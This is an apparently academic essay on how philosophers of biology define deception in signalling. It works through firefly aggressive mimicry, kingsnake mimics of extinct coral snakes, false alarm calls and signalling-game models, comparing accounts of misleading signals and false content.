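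The argument does count against the phrase "at the expense of the receiver". In "Center" the male averages 9.33 out of a possible 10, which is 2.67 more than he would get without signals. Calling him a victim because he would have got 2 more on one occasion misdescribes the relationship. To say that one player exploits another, we need to compare whole codes and ask what each player could reasonably have expected. We can say that a particular signal misled him and that the sender gained by it without making that comparison.

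Davis reaches a similar conclusion from an example about people. Masks are scarce in a pandemic, and a health agency advises the public against buying them so that doctors can have enough. If we ask only whether the right acts follow in each state, the agency may have done well. Davis accepts that agents with different interests will be strategic about what they share, but in the commentary he still distinguishes signals designed to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from signals designed to control the decisions of others. One reader replied that the agency would lose credibility the next time it gave advice, a loss that a single round of the game leaves out. The agency could also have told people that masks work and asked them to leave the supply for doctors. If enough people had agreed, the masks would have gone to the same places without the agency misleading anyone.

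## Mimicry that receivers already expect: fireflies and harmless snakes

Skyrms offers fireflies as a clear case of deception. When a female of the genus *Photuris* sees a male of the genus *Photinus*, she gives the flash with which a female of his own species would answer him, then eats him when he arrives. "I would say that this qualifies as deception, wouldn't you?" Skyrms writes, in a passage that Fallis and Lewis quote. Most people would agree, but on the accuracy test, the flash stops being deceptive once enough predators use it. Harmless snakes that look like venomous ones raise a worse problem, because some still seem to benefit from the resemblance after the venomous species has died out locally. In that case, even Skyrms's own misinformation clause no longer applies.

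### Fireflies that answer with another species' flash

In most firefly species, a flying male flashes in a pattern specific to his species, and a perched female answers after a set delay. The entomologist James Lloyd looked for *Photinus* females by imitating the males with a pocket flashlight. On five occasions, Lloyd reports in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris* (1965), *Photuris* females answered him instead. One in Virginia flashed 5.5 seconds after his light and one in Illinois 2.2 seconds after it, each matching the delay of the *Photinus* species he was looking for. In Florida he watched a female answer twelve passing males in half an hour, dimming her flashes as they got closer. Eight came within a metre of her before she stopped answering, and she caught the twelfth.

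Biologists call this aggressive mimicry, because the mimic copies a signal to attract prey. By 1984 they had observed it in ten *Photuris* species, one of which preys on at least 11 other species, according to Lloyd's *Occurrence of Aggressive Mimicry in Fireflies*. A male may be more likely to meet a mimic than a female of his own species. *Firefly Femmes Fatales* (El-Hani, Queiroz and Stjernfelt, 2009) describes a study in which Lloyd followed 199 *Photinus* males for 10.9 miles while they flashed 7,988 patterns. Two females of their own species and 11 *Photuris* females answered them.

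Most males that approach a predator survive. El-Hani and colleagues put the capture rate at about 10–15% of attempts. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of hunting females in a Mexican forest, nine of which ended in a capture. The researchers didn't mark the females, so they may have watched some on several nights. They also cite earlier field results from Lloyd that range from 4% to 54%, depending on the prey species.

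The males in the Mexican study often hovered within a metre of a predator for several minutes, exchanging flashes without coming closer, and dropped out of the air if she moved towards them. They approached females of their own species more directly. This caution probably saves many of them. In *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi*, an earlier study of the same two species, Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues (2022) shut one male in a container with each of 16 *Photuris* females, and the females ate 13 of the males.

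Some males exploit their rivals' fear of predators. When several *Photinus macdermotti* males gather near a female, they insert extra flashes into each other's patterns. El-Hani and colleagues report Lloyd's interpretation that the extra flashes resemble those of a hunting *Photuris* and may make rivals give up. This could work only on males that already respond to signs of a predator.

### What the flash does to the probabilities

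Suppose that when a male flashes, the probability that there is a mate nearby is 0.2, the probability that there is a predator is 0.1, and the probability that there is neither is 0.7. Mates always answer with the mating flash, and predators answer with the same flash with frequency q. The probability of a predator after a flash is then

P(predator | flash) = 0.1q / (0.2 + 0.1q).

The table shows what happens as predators use the flash more often. The last two columns show how inaccurate the male's probabilities are when the flash comes from a predator.

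| | Mate | Predator | Logarithmic | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any flash | 0.200 | 0.100 | 3.32 | 1.34 |
| After a flash, q = 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 4.39 | 1.81 |
| After a flash, q = 0.3 | 0.870 | 0.130 | 2.94 | 1.51 |
| After a flash, q = 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 2.32 | 1.28 |
| After a flash, q = 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.58 | 0.89 |

If predators use the flash with probability q = 0.1, a predator's flash lowers the male's probability of a predator from 0.1 to 0.048 and misleads him on both the logarithmic and Brier rules. If predators always use the flash (q = 1), it raises that probability to 0.333 and improves his accuracy on both rules. The flash stops being misleading at a q of about 0.22 on the logarithmic rule and about 0.44 on the Brier rule. On Skyrms's clause, a predator's flash is misinformation at every q above zero, because it raises the male's probability of a mate from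 0.2 to at least 0.667 when no mate is there.

The logarithmic threshold is low because a signal raises the probability of any state in which senders use it more often than average. Most of the time nobody is there to answer the male, so the average is low, and predators can exceed it without flashing very often.

So a predator deceives the male if predators like her use the flash occasionally, but not if they use it every time. Yet the flash, the male's approach and the predator's meal may be exactly the same in both cases.

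The problem may well arise in nature. In Lloyd's study, 11 of the 13 females that answered were predators, so the probability that an answer came from a predator was about 85%. On the logarithmic rule, a predator's answer could have misled a male only if a predator had been within range more than 85% of the time and had nearly always stayed silent. In that field, a mating flash was apparently excellent evidence of a predator, but thirteen answers are too few to establish how often this happens elsewhere.

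Approaching could be a male's best response even where most of the answers come from predators, because a male who ignores every answer gets no matings. Suppose that predators catch one in ten of the males that approach them, and that a male who reaches a mate always mates. When q is 1, a male who approaches every flash gets 20 matings for each time he would be caught. With Lloyd's counts, he gets slightly fewer than two.

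False signals can mislead even when receivers expect some of them. If a poker player always bets heavily on a strong hand, a bluff lowers the probability that his hand is weak, unless he bluffs on every weak hand. The same would be true of the fireflies if every place contained either a mate or a predator. With the same two-to-one ratio of mates to predators, the flash would lower the probability of a predator below one-third whenever q is below 1. The result changes because there may also be nobody there. The flash correctly rules this out, and on the accuracy test that can outweigh the error about who is flashing.

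### Is an expected flash still deceptive?

Fallis and Lewis accept the result. They agree that the flash misled males when the mimicry first began. They argue that once males have adjusted, the flash only eliminates a false possibility and leaves the ratio between the others unchanged, as the empty cup does in the shell game. Skyrms himself observed that you can take the flash to mean "I am the kind who sends this signal", which is true. Fallis and Lewis admit that the established flash seems deceptive, but they would rather give up this judgement than say that learning a cup is empty misleads you.

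A comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* makes this harder to accept. It describes a population in which 2% are evil people who lie, 49% are evil people who tell the truth, and 49% are good people who tell the truth. A stranger tells you he is good. If he is an evil liar, your probability for the true state has risen from 2% to 3.9%, so on the logarithmic rule he hasn't misled you. But your probability that he is good has risen from 49% to 96%, and surely he has misled you about that. The Brier rule does better here, since your inaccuracy rises from 1.44 to 1.85. This counts against the logarithmic rule, although that rule gave more sensible answers about empty cups.

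The example also shows that the verdict depends on how finely we divide the states. If the only states are "good" and "evil", the liar misleads you under either rule, because the probability of "evil" falls from 51% to 3.9%. Similarly, if we ask only whether the firefly has found a mate, a predator's flash always misleads him. Even when q is 1, it lowers the probability that there is no mate from 0.8 to 0.333.

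Perhaps we should ask whether a signal misleads the receiver about a particular question, but then we have to choose the question. If the ball in a shell game is under the second cup, turning over the empty third cup makes you less accurate about whether the ball is under the first. In general, a signal makes someone less accurate about whether a false state obtains exactly when it raises that state's probability, so if any question will do, we are back to Skyrms's clause. Another comment on the same post suggests a way to choose. The predator benefits because the male approaches when he thinks a mate is more likely, which is a good reason to care about his error about mates. But an empty patch of grass and a predator have very different consequences for him, so a test that treats them as the same state leaves out something he needs to know.

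A second option is to require only that the sender keep the receiver from becoming better informed, even if he isn't misled. Sobel's definition does this by comparing the signal with others the sender could have used. A *Photuris* female has another signal. Maquitico and colleagues saw one courting a male of her own species while she answered passing *Photinus* males with clearly different flashes. If she had given her own species' flash to a *Photinus* male who knew what it meant, he would have known she was a *Photuris*. The *Photinus* mating flash she gives him is therefore deceptive on Sobel's definition at every q. But the definition can't distinguish luring a male from hiding from him. It also counts silence as deceptive, because a predator who sits in the dark leaves the male less certain of her presence than her own species' flash would.

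Birch's definition handles this better. Males approach the flash because approaching has led males to mates, and the flash raises the probability of a mate however many predators use it. Flashing persists among predators because males approach. A predator's flash is therefore deceptive at every q, but its silence isn't deceptive if it gains nothing when the male flies on.

The remaining option is to change what the flash means. Queiroz, Stjernfelt and El-Hani, in *Dicent Symbols in Mimicry*, treat it as a proposition that a receptive *Photinus* female is at this spot. That proposition is false when a predator sends the flash, however many predators do so. But this requires an explanation of why the flash doesn't mean "mate or predator" instead.

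### Mimics without a model

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species benefits from looking like a dangerous one, called the model. Several harmless snakes in the Americas have bright bands like those of the highly venomous coral snakes. The obvious explanation, that predators avoid the bands, has been controversial. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, attribute the controversy to a conflict between the theory and the snakes' actual distribution and abundance. Their comparison of species across the Americas supports the mimicry explanation.

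Researchers study predators directly by leaving clay snakes in the wild and looking for bite marks. *Evaluating the utility of camera traps in field studies of predation* describes such experiments in Ecuador, Mexico and North Carolina, with replicas of coral snakes and their presumed mimics. It is harder to find out whether a closer resemblance helps a living snake survive. *The banded colour patterns of sea snakes discourage attack by predatory fishes* notes that data on this are rare even for very precise mimics.

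The most awkward case for theories of deception comes from the Sandhills of North Carolina, where coral snakes died out around 1960 but a harmless mimic, the scarlet kingsnake, still lives. *Problems for Predictive Information* describes a 2014 study by Akcali and Pfennig, which found that kingsnakes collected in the decades after the coral snakes disappeared had come to resemble them more closely. Kingsnakes in other regions did not change in this way over the same period, and neither did similar non-mimic snakes in the Sandhills, so the change is unlikely to be an accident of the local environment. This evidence concerns only the snakes' appearance, so we have to infer from it that predators still avoid the bands.

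*Problems for Predictive Information* uses a hypothetical population in which 25% of all snakes are venomous, but 80% of those with bright bands are. These proportions would hold if there were 100 snakes, made up as follows:

| | Banded | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Venomous | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless | 5 | 70 |

A harmless snake's bands lower the probability of the true state, "harmless", from 0.75 to 0.2. With only two states, this is misleading under every scoring rule, and it is also misinformation under Skyrms's clause. Both would remain true until 60 of the 75 harmless snakes had bands, since bands would then be equally common among harmless and venomous snakes.

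Now suppose that the 20 banded venomous snakes die out. Of the 80 snakes left, five are venomous, and none of those has bands. The bands therefore raise the probability that a snake is harmless from about 0.94 to 1, which makes them perfect evidence of the truth by any test that relies on current probabilities. Yet predators that have learned or evolved to avoid banded snakes will still avoid them, and the mimics will still benefit.

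The accuracy test gives its odd result for fireflies because the males have adjusted to their predators. In the Sandhills, the predators apparently haven't adjusted. If they were playing a best response, they would attack banded snakes in preference to plain ones. Fallis and Lewis's examples don't cover this case, since their receivers always play a best response, but their test for misleading signals gives the wrong answer here too. The test uses the posterior, which is what a predator could infer from the bands if it were well adapted.

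*Problems for Predictive Information* suggests a test that ignores the current probabilities. It starts from Thom Scott-Phillips's view that a signal and the response to it are both designed, by natural selection for instance, to play their parts in the interaction. A signal is then dishonest if the response can't fulfil its biological function in the circumstances. Predators avoid banded snakes because this has protected them from venom, and avoiding a kingsnake protects them from nothing. Here is how the main tests classify the snakes and the fireflies:

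| Is the signal misleading, deceptive or dishonest? | Firefly, q = 0.1 | Firefly, q = 1 | Kingsnake, with coral snakes | Kingsnake, without coral snakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms's misinformation clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy, on either rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sobel's comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Birch's definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Function of the response | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

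Birch's definition fails in the last column because it requires the signal to raise the probability of the state in which the response is beneficial, and the bands no longer do that. The test based on function gives the intuitive answer in all four cases, but it can't be a complete definition of deception because it also counts some errors. When a lookout mistakes a pigeon for a hawk and raises the alarm, her flock's flight can't fulfil its function. We would still need something like the benefit clause to separate deception from error.

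We could keep the probabilities but use the receiver's own. A predator that avoids banded snakes behaves as if they were likely to be venomous, and we could call the bands misleading because they produce this false expectation. *Problems for Predictive Information* considers a similar change to the theory of information and objects that the information would no longer come from the signal. An ancient sailor might believe that storms show Poseidon's anger, but no information about Poseidon passes from the storm to the sailor. This objection is serious for a theory of how signals transmit information, but it matters less for deception, where the question is whether the receiver has been misled. A more practical difficulty is that we can't infer a definite probability from avoidance. If a bite is deadly enough, a predator should avoid banded snakes even when very few of them are venomous.

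Another way to keep the probabilities is to count snakes over a larger area or a longer time. Coral snakes survive in other regions, and they lived in the Sandhills until about 1960, so on a wider count the bands may still be evidence of venom. *Problems for Predictive Information* replies that if being fooled does receivers little harm, mimics could eventually outnumber their models even in a count going back to the origin of the signal. That is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that a wider count would fail for the kingsnakes. We would still need a reason to choose one period over another, and the choice also affects the fireflies. If we include enough generations from before predators began to copy the mating flash, the average value of q falls below 0.22, and the flash that Fallis and Lewis consider merely sneaky becomes misleading again.

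## Signals with false content

If the predatory firefly's flash means that a mate is waiting, the flash is false, and we can call it deceptive without working out whether it leaves the male better or worse informed. This requires the flash to have content that can be false, and Skyrms's theory doesn't give it any.

### Why Skyrms's content is always true

For Skyrms, a signal's propositional content is that the actual state is one of those the signal doesn't rule out. This content would be false only if a sender sent the signal in a state it rules out, and Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that this can't happen. A signal rules out a state only if the probability of that state given the signal is zero. Skyrms identifies probabilities with frequencies, so a probability of zero means that nobody sends the signal in that state. If somebody does, the signal no longer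 rules the state out. The predator's flash therefore means something like "mate or predator", which is true whichever of them sends it.

Birch rejects relaxing the standard so that a signal means "mate" if it makes a mate at least 95% probable, for reasons that Dretske gave. If one signal makes a second signal 95% probable, and the second makes a hawk 95% probable, the first may make a hawk only about 90% probable, so the content would be lost along the chain. A signal could also mean each of two things without meaning both together. With the firefly numbers used earlier, the relaxed standard would imply that the flash means "mate" when predators use it one time in ten but not when they use it three times in ten, so a predator's flash would no longer have the false content "mate" once predators used it often enough.

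### What the signal would mean in better circumstances

The philosopher Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that the content of a representation is what it would indicate under certain "fidelity conditions", which may not hold at present. The difficulty is to say which conditions. Birch takes them from game theory. At a separating equilibrium, each state has its own signal, which senders give in that state and no other. On his account, the content of a signal is the set of states compatible with the information it would carry at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's current state. "Nearest" has three senses:

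- If the population is already at a separating equilibrium, that is the nearest one.
- If the game has separating equilibria but the population isn't at one, the nearest is roughly the one that requires the smallest change in behaviour.
- If the game has none, the nearest is the one that the smallest change to the game itself would create, for example a change in the cost of signalling.

Birch illustrates the last sense with Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game. The sender is either healthy or needy, and a related donor can give it a resource, which lowers the donor's own chance of survival. For some payoffs the game has a "hybrid" equilibrium, in which needy senders always signal, healthy ones sometimes do, and donors respond to the signal only some of the time. Biologists say that the healthy senders "lie", but because both types send the signal, it rules out neither state and so has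 no propositional content on Skyrms's account.

Suppose that water is worth 0.9 to a needy sender and 0.5 to a healthy one, that giving it costs the donor 0.4, and that signalling costs 0.2. The two animals have a relatedness of one half, so the sender's inclusive fitness falls by half the donor's loss, or 0.2. A healthy sender who gets the water is still 0.1 better off, so signalling can be worth a try. If signalling cost 0.3 instead, that gain would disappear, and there could be an equilibrium in which only needy senders signal. The signal therefore means "I am needy", and it is false when a healthy sender gives it. (An equilibrium in which only healthy senders signal is possible too, but it requires biologically implausible values, such as very high relatedness.)

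The rule probably also gives the intuitive result for fireflies. No equilibrium separates predators from mates as long as predators benefit from copying the mating flash. If they lost enough by copying it, they would keep to their own species' flash, and only mates would give the mating flash. So the flash means "mate", and a predator who gives it sends a false signal, however common such predators are.

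The rule works less well for the vague female in Skyrms's game, who sends signal 1 whether she is terrestrial or amphibious. Suppose there is a third signal that nobody uses. The population could reach a separating equilibrium if either the amphibious or the terrestrial females switched to signal 3. Signal 1 would then mean "terrestrial" in the first case and "amphibious" in the second. The two changes are the same size, so the rule gives signal 1 no determinate content.

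If the distance between equilibria also depends on the male's behaviour, his response to signal 3 can break the tie. A male who would go to the water after signal 3 is already behaving as he would if it meant "amphibious". That makes "terrestrial" the content of signal 1, so an amphibious female who sends signal 1 sends a falsehood. It is hard to believe that the male's response to a signal he never receives could make her signal a lie rather than just vague.

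Birch acknowledges a related problem in a game with 100 states and 99 signals, where 98 signals each identify one state and the last covers the remaining two. Adding a signal would make a separating equilibrium possible, but nothing determines which of the two states the old signal would then indicate. It would be extreme to conclude that the old signal has no content. He suggests we might count the two states as one, but then we need some principle for dividing up states.

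Skyrms and Barrett object that the nearest equilibrium may be far from how the players actually behave. In their example, sender and receiver have the same interests, and there are three states and three signals. The sender gives signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3 she gives signal 2 one time in a hundred and signal 3 otherwise. The receiver nearly always responds to signal 1 with the act that suits state 1. At the nearest separating equilibrium, each signal goes with the state of the same number, so under Birch's rule signal 2 means "state 2", even though she has only ever sent it in state 3. The result is the same if she sends signal 2 in state 3 49% of the time, so we can't dismiss the case as a rare slip.

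Skyrms and Barrett look for a signal's content in contexts where sender and receiver have a common interest. In their model, nature picks a context and then a state. They set aside the contexts in which interests conflict and take the signal's content to be the information it carries at the equilibrium of the remaining game. The word "wolf" doesn't get its meaning from the boy who cries wolf, and wouldn't even if false cries outnumbered true ones. Similarly, the firefly's flash means "I am a sexually receptive *Photinus*" because it indicates this between males and females of that species, and it is false when a predator sends it. If receivers are wary even in common-interest contexts, so that behaviour there only approximates a separating equilibrium, they borrow Birch's idea and use the equilibrium it approximates.

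They support the account with a model based on the capuchins' false alarms. A sender and receiver first learn to use one signal for a predator and another for no predator, becoming more likely to repeat choices that succeed. The sender then acquires a second mechanism that can replace the honest signal with the predator call. Half of all occasions involve a predator, and half involve an opportunity to steal food, so on a quarter of occasions there is food to steal and no predator, and the sender can safely lie. In simulations, the sender lied successfully on about 90% of these occasions. The receiver still nearly always responded correctly on the others, so the call could keep its meaning while the sender exploited it.

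This account does not cover signals that have no honest context. In Skyrms's game, only aquatic females want exactly what the male wants, and they never send signal 1. Signal 1 therefore has no content, either in the original equilibrium or in the variant that Fallis and Lewis consider clearly deceptive, where an amphibious female sometimes sends the signal that usually comes from terrestrial ones. Skyrms and Barrett accept that their conditions may not always hold, and that the account then does not apply. Artiga, Birch and Martínez write in *The Meaning of Biological Signals* that Godfrey-Smith criticised both this proposal and Birch's in 2020, and argued that functional content handles deception better.

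### What keeps the signal in use

Shea and colleagues define functional content by asking in which states a signal benefits the players enough to keep them using it. The population must be at an equilibrium that selection maintains, and the receiver must respond to the signal differently from at least one other. They then compare each player's payoff with a baseline, which is the average that player would get if the receiver ignored all signals and chose the best single act. For each state,

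weight = posterior × the smaller of the two players' gains over their baselines.

A state's weight is zero unless both players gain. Dividing the weights by their total makes them add up to one. Put in words, the signal's content is that one of the states with a non-zero weight obtains.

In Skyrms's game, the male's baseline payoff is 6.67 and the female's is 4. After signal 1 he gets 8 and she gets 10, whether she is terrestrial or amphibious. Both gain in both states, the smaller of their two gains is 1.33 in each state, and the two states are equally probable given the signal, so the functional content is (1/2, 1/2, 0), or "terrestrial or amphibious". That content is true every time she sends the signal. Shea and colleagues conclude that she strategically withholds information but doesn't deceive.

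Their own example of deception is a game in which males advertise their quality to females. Compared with not mating on that occasion, a female gains by mating with a high-quality male and loses by mating with a low-quality one. High-quality males always give a costly signal, and low-quality males give it often enough to make up half of the signallers. Females accept half the time. Both players exceed their baselines only when the male is of high quality, so the signal means "high quality" and is false when a low-quality male sends it. He deceives the female if she then mates with him, but has only attempted to deceive her if she refuses.

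Skyrms and Barrett apply the rule to the fireflies. A male who saw no flash wouldn't know where to go, so the baseline is that he doesn't approach. A predator gains when he comes to her flash, but he doesn't. Both sides gain only if the flash comes from a receptive female of his own species, so that is what the flash means. Here is how the rules compare on the flash and on the two versions of Skyrms's game:

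| What fixes the content | Predator's flash | Signal 1 in Skyrms's equilibrium | Signal 1 from an amphibious female in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states it doesn't rule out | "Mate or predator": true | "Terrestrial or amphibious": true | "Terrestrial or amphibious": true |
| The nearest separating equilibrium | "Mate": false | Not determinate, unless the male's behaviour breaks the tie | "Terrestrial": false |
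| Use where interests coincide | "Mate": false | No content | No content |
| The states in which both players gain | "Mate": false | "Terrestrial or amphibious": true | "Terrestrial or amphibious": true |

The last column shows that a signal can mislead the receiver about the probabilities without having false functional content, which is a problem for replacing the accuracy test with a test for false content. When an amphibious female sends signal 1 in the variant, she misleads the male about her type. But he still goes to the beach, where both players gain with either type of female, so the functional content is the same as the posteriors, (7/9, 2/9, 0). This content still means "terrestrial or amphibious", which is true.

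Functional content can also be false without deception. Shea and colleagues describe a game in which sender and receiver always get the same payoff but have only two signals for three states. The sender gives signal 1 in states 1 and 2, and the receiver responds with an act that yields a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. The baseline payoff is also 4, so the act brings no gain in state 2, and the signal's functional content is "state 1". By the reasoning that makes a low-quality male's signal false in their mating game, this signal must be false whenever the sender gives it in state 2, although they count the mating game as their first case of false content. If the payoff in state 2 were 4.1, the content would be "state 1 or state 2", and the signal would be true. This does not count as deception, because they also require benefit and harm, but a small difference in payoffs has made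 the signal false even though both partners are doing as well as they can.

In some versions of the Philip Sidney game, signalling reduces fitness so much that both players would do better if the receiver ignored the signals. No state then benefits both players, so the signals have no functional content, even if only needy senders give them. Shea and colleagues could accept this result, since they meant functional content to reflect successful coordination, but they also consider a more local baseline. In another game, the sender gains from a signal in one state and the receiver gains from it in a different one. Shea and colleagues can give the signal a separate content for each player, but they have no settled view about what content the players share.

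Fallis and Lewis had earlier accepted that the predator's flash stops misleading males once they have adjusted to it. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), they still hold that the receiver of a mimic's signal learns something true, namely that the sender is either the real thing or a mimic. But they offer a new account of propositional content, meant to explain how mimicry nevertheless misleads and deceives him. They also argue that earlier accounts of content and of deception misclassify certain signals.

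### Deceiving by copying

Artiga and Paternotte locate the false content in the receiver. They start from mimicry, in which a trait's function is to put an observer in the same representational state that a model would, by partly copying that model. A representational state is any internal state that is about the world and can be accurate or inaccurate, so it needn't involve concepts or sophisticated thought. Mimicry is deceptive when the trait's function is to produce a representational state with false content.

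A stick insect is deceptive because it partly copies a branch, and the function of the resemblance is to make a predator represent a branch where there is none. Similarly, a predatory firefly copies females of the species whose males it eats, and a liar copies what an honest person would say. The thing copied doesn't have to exist. One caterpillar resembles a snake but no particular species of snake, and a liar can use a sentence that nobody has spoken before. Some mimicry isn't deceptive. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird may not know which one it sees, but it correctly expects a bad meal.

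The definition revises Artiga and Paternotte's earlier one, in which a deceptive trait has the function of causing a "misinformative state". They report that Birch, as well as Fallis and Lewis, objected that the earlier definition excludes insects if such a state is a false belief, and includes merely vague signals if it is any rise in the probability of a false state. They reply that a misinformative state is a false representational state. They distinguish withholding the truth from deception, so a female who signals vaguely in Skyrms's game wouldn't deceive the male if she only kept him from learning which type she was.

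Artiga and Paternotte also argue that starting from signalling games leads philosophers to the wrong kind of definition. A game specifies states, signals, acts, strategies and payoffs, but usually doesn't specify what the players represent. Philosophers who start from a game therefore try to define deception in terms of payoffs or signals. But they say that some deceivers gain nothing, that a stick insect deceives without sending signals, and that a true signal can deceive. In a double bluff, for example, someone knows that you distrust him, so he truthfully tells you that a road is dangerous to make you think it is safe.

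The double bluff is the best of these examples. It counts against any definition that requires the signal to be false, as Shea and colleagues' does, because only the receiver's belief is false. The stick insect is less decisive. Artiga and Paternotte report that Fallis and Lewis treat twigs as "degenerate senders", whose interests never vary, so that a game can include both the twig and the insect. Artiga and Paternotte reply that a general account of mimicry shouldn't need payoffs. They don't reject the games, however, and suggest using the accounts of content by Birch, Shea and colleagues, and Skyrms and Barrett to work out when a signal produces a false representation.

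Artiga and Paternotte offer two replies to the worry that their definition, unlike Skyrms's, excludes bacteria. Bacteria may have some minimal form of cognition, in which case they can be deceived. If they don't, the interaction only looks like deception because it has features that usually accompany deception, such as a gain for the sender and a loss for the receiver.

### History or present payoffs?

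In the Sandhills, where coral snakes died out, predators gain nothing by avoiding the scarlet kingsnake, so under Shea and colleagues' rule its bands have no functional content and can't be false. Skyrms and Barrett's rule gives the bands no false content either, because the venomous snakes that shared predators' interest in avoiding a fight are gone. Artiga and Paternotte can still call the bands deceptive, because functions can come from past selection and they explicitly allow mimicry to persist where the mimicked species is absent.

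Using a signal's history gives the better answer here, but it can give a worse one when the signal's use changes. Suppose a flock's hawk call gradually becomes a call to gather at food, and the birds respond by coming to eat. If the distant past determined the call's content, every food call would be a false report of a hawk. Skyrms and Barrett explain that this is why Godfrey-Smith departed from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who based a signal's meaning on why it evolved. Godfrey-Smith bases it on why evolution keeps the signal in use. Counting only recent history would be a compromise, but it requires a cutoff, such as how long after coral snakes disappeared the bands stopped meaning "venomous".

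Birch avoids relying on history, since the nearest equilibrium depends on where the population is now. But he admits there are several ways to measure nearness. For example, the equilibrium that requires the smallest change in behaviour might not be the one the population would reach soonest. If the measures give different results, he would rather say there is no fact about which equilibrium is nearest than choose one arbitrarily.

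### Is the definition still about information?

Skyrms wanted his definition of deception to be "information-based, rather than depending on imputed propositional content that is false". Artiga and Paternotte quote this passage and disagree with it. Birch's account stays close to Skyrms's aim because it still treats content as information, though it is the information the signal would carry in other circumstances. Shea and colleagues distinguish functional content from informational content. In functional content, payoffs determine which states count, and the posteriors affect the weights.

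All these accounts depend on how we divide the world into states. Vervet monkeys have a distinctive alarm call for leopards, and they occasionally give it for cheetahs. If leopards and cheetahs are different states, Birch can say that the call means "leopard" and is false when given for a cheetah, but if "large cat" is a single state, the call is true in both cases. Birch calls this the partition problem and has no solution, though he points out that every information-theoretic account of content faces it.

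Artiga, in *Models, Information and Meaning*, says we need to know both how many states there are and what each one stands for, since a state could represent a leopard, its spotted fur or its growl. He argues that any solution faces a dilemma. If the modeller chooses the states to suit her purposes, the meaning of a vervet's call depends on her choice, but vervets presumably understood their calls before anyone modelled them. If she chooses the states that the calls are really about, she has already assumed a theory of meaning and can't use the model to provide one.

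Birch mentions that we could treat two states as the same if their payoffs are identical in all circumstances. This would separate the firefly's mates from his predators and stop us from making every signal true by grouping together all the states in which senders use it. But in nature, payoffs vary with small differences in the environment. A leopard ten metres away is more dangerous than one fifty metres away, so these would count as different states, and hardly any population would come close to having a separate signal for each state.

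## Uses that undermine a signal, and uses that depart from the common one

Two further proposals define deception by comparing the deceptive use of a signal with its other uses, and neither requires first deciding what the signal means. Godfrey-Smith's test is whether the signalling would survive if the deceptive use became more common. McWhirter's is whether the sender uses the signal differently from the rest of the population. Both tests suit ordinary lies, which work because most people who say the same thing are sincere.

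### False alarms

In a few sentences of his review of Skyrms's book, Godfrey-Smith proposes that deceptive uses of a signal are the "non-maintaining" ones, which would undermine the arrangement between sender and receiver if they became more common. A "maintaining" use helps to keep sender and receiver behaving as they do. His main example of deception is a male vervet monkey that gives false alarm calls to interfere with a rival's arrival. Vervets keep giving and heeding alarm calls for a definite reason, which leaves some room to exploit the calls.

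He also counts the predatory firefly's flash as non-maintaining. But he doesn't distinguish between maintaining and non-maintaining uses in Skyrms's original equilibrium, where terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal, because both types' uses contribute equally to keeping the male going to the beach. So his proposal gives the intuitive answer about vague signals without a scoring rule.

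The philosopher J. L. Mackie had similarly argued that when people deceive too often, the deception is likely to stop working. For the same reason, some animal deceivers may remain a minority. Artiga and Paternotte mention male scorpion flies, which sometimes imitate females to get the insects that courting males offer, and then give these insects to real females. If most apparent females were males, courting males would presumably do better to stop offering insects. Fork-tailed drongos, African birds that raise false alarms, vary their alarms, which may make listeners slower to learn to ignore them.

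### What "more common" means

Fallis and Lewis turn the proposal into a formal test. They suppose that the sender becomes more likely to give a particular signal in a particular state, if necessary until the probability reaches 1. If the receiver at some point has a better response to the signal than his present one, sending it in that state is a non-maintaining use.

The jumpy lookout gives the sharp call for nine hawks in ten, and hawks are present half the time. The flock's best response to the call is to flee. If she also gave it on more than nine in ten occasions without a hawk, the birds should ignore it and feed, so her false alarms are non-maintaining. Her true alarms are maintaining, because calling for every hawk would only give the flock more reason to flee.

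The test gives the same result whether she raises false alarms to steal food or because pigeons startle her. It doesn't include the sender's payoffs, so it can't separate deception from error. Godfrey-Smith writes of "exploitative uses" and presumably means only cases where the sender gains, but a definition would have to state that condition.

The firefly example shows an ambiguity. The formal test increases how often predators flash but keeps the number of predators fixed. In the earlier example, even if every predator in range used the mating flash, a male should keep approaching unless being caught would lose him more than 20 matings. As long as he should keep approaching, the flash is a maintaining use, although Godfrey-Smith offers it as an example of the opposite.

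We could get the answer he wants by letting the number of predators rise too. But if we also let the number of amphibious females rise in Skyrms's game, the vague signal becomes non-maintaining. Once they are more than four times as common as terrestrial females, the male should respond to the shared signal by going to the water instead of the beach. So if "more common" means that only the use of the signal rises, the firefly may not count as deceptive, but if the number of senders can rise too, the female counts as deceptive when she is only being vague.

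### Deception that doesn't wear out

Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, presents games in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as you like without stopping the transfer of information from sender to receiver. A change to the flock example shows how this can happen. Suppose that hawks are present only one time in ten, that escaping a real hawk is worth 12 to the flock, and that the lookout raises a false alarm on 85% of the occasions when there is no hawk. The flock's expected payoffs are then as follows:

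| | Probability of a hawk | Flee | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any call | 0.100 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| After a sharp call | 0.105 | 1.26 | 0.89 |
| After a soft call | 0.069 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Nearly nine in ten sharp calls are false alarms, and each is slightly misleading. Yet the birds should still flee after a sharp call and feed after a soft one. If hawks were rarer, escape were more valuable and the lookout missed fewer hawks, the proportion of false alarms could be arbitrarily close to 100%.

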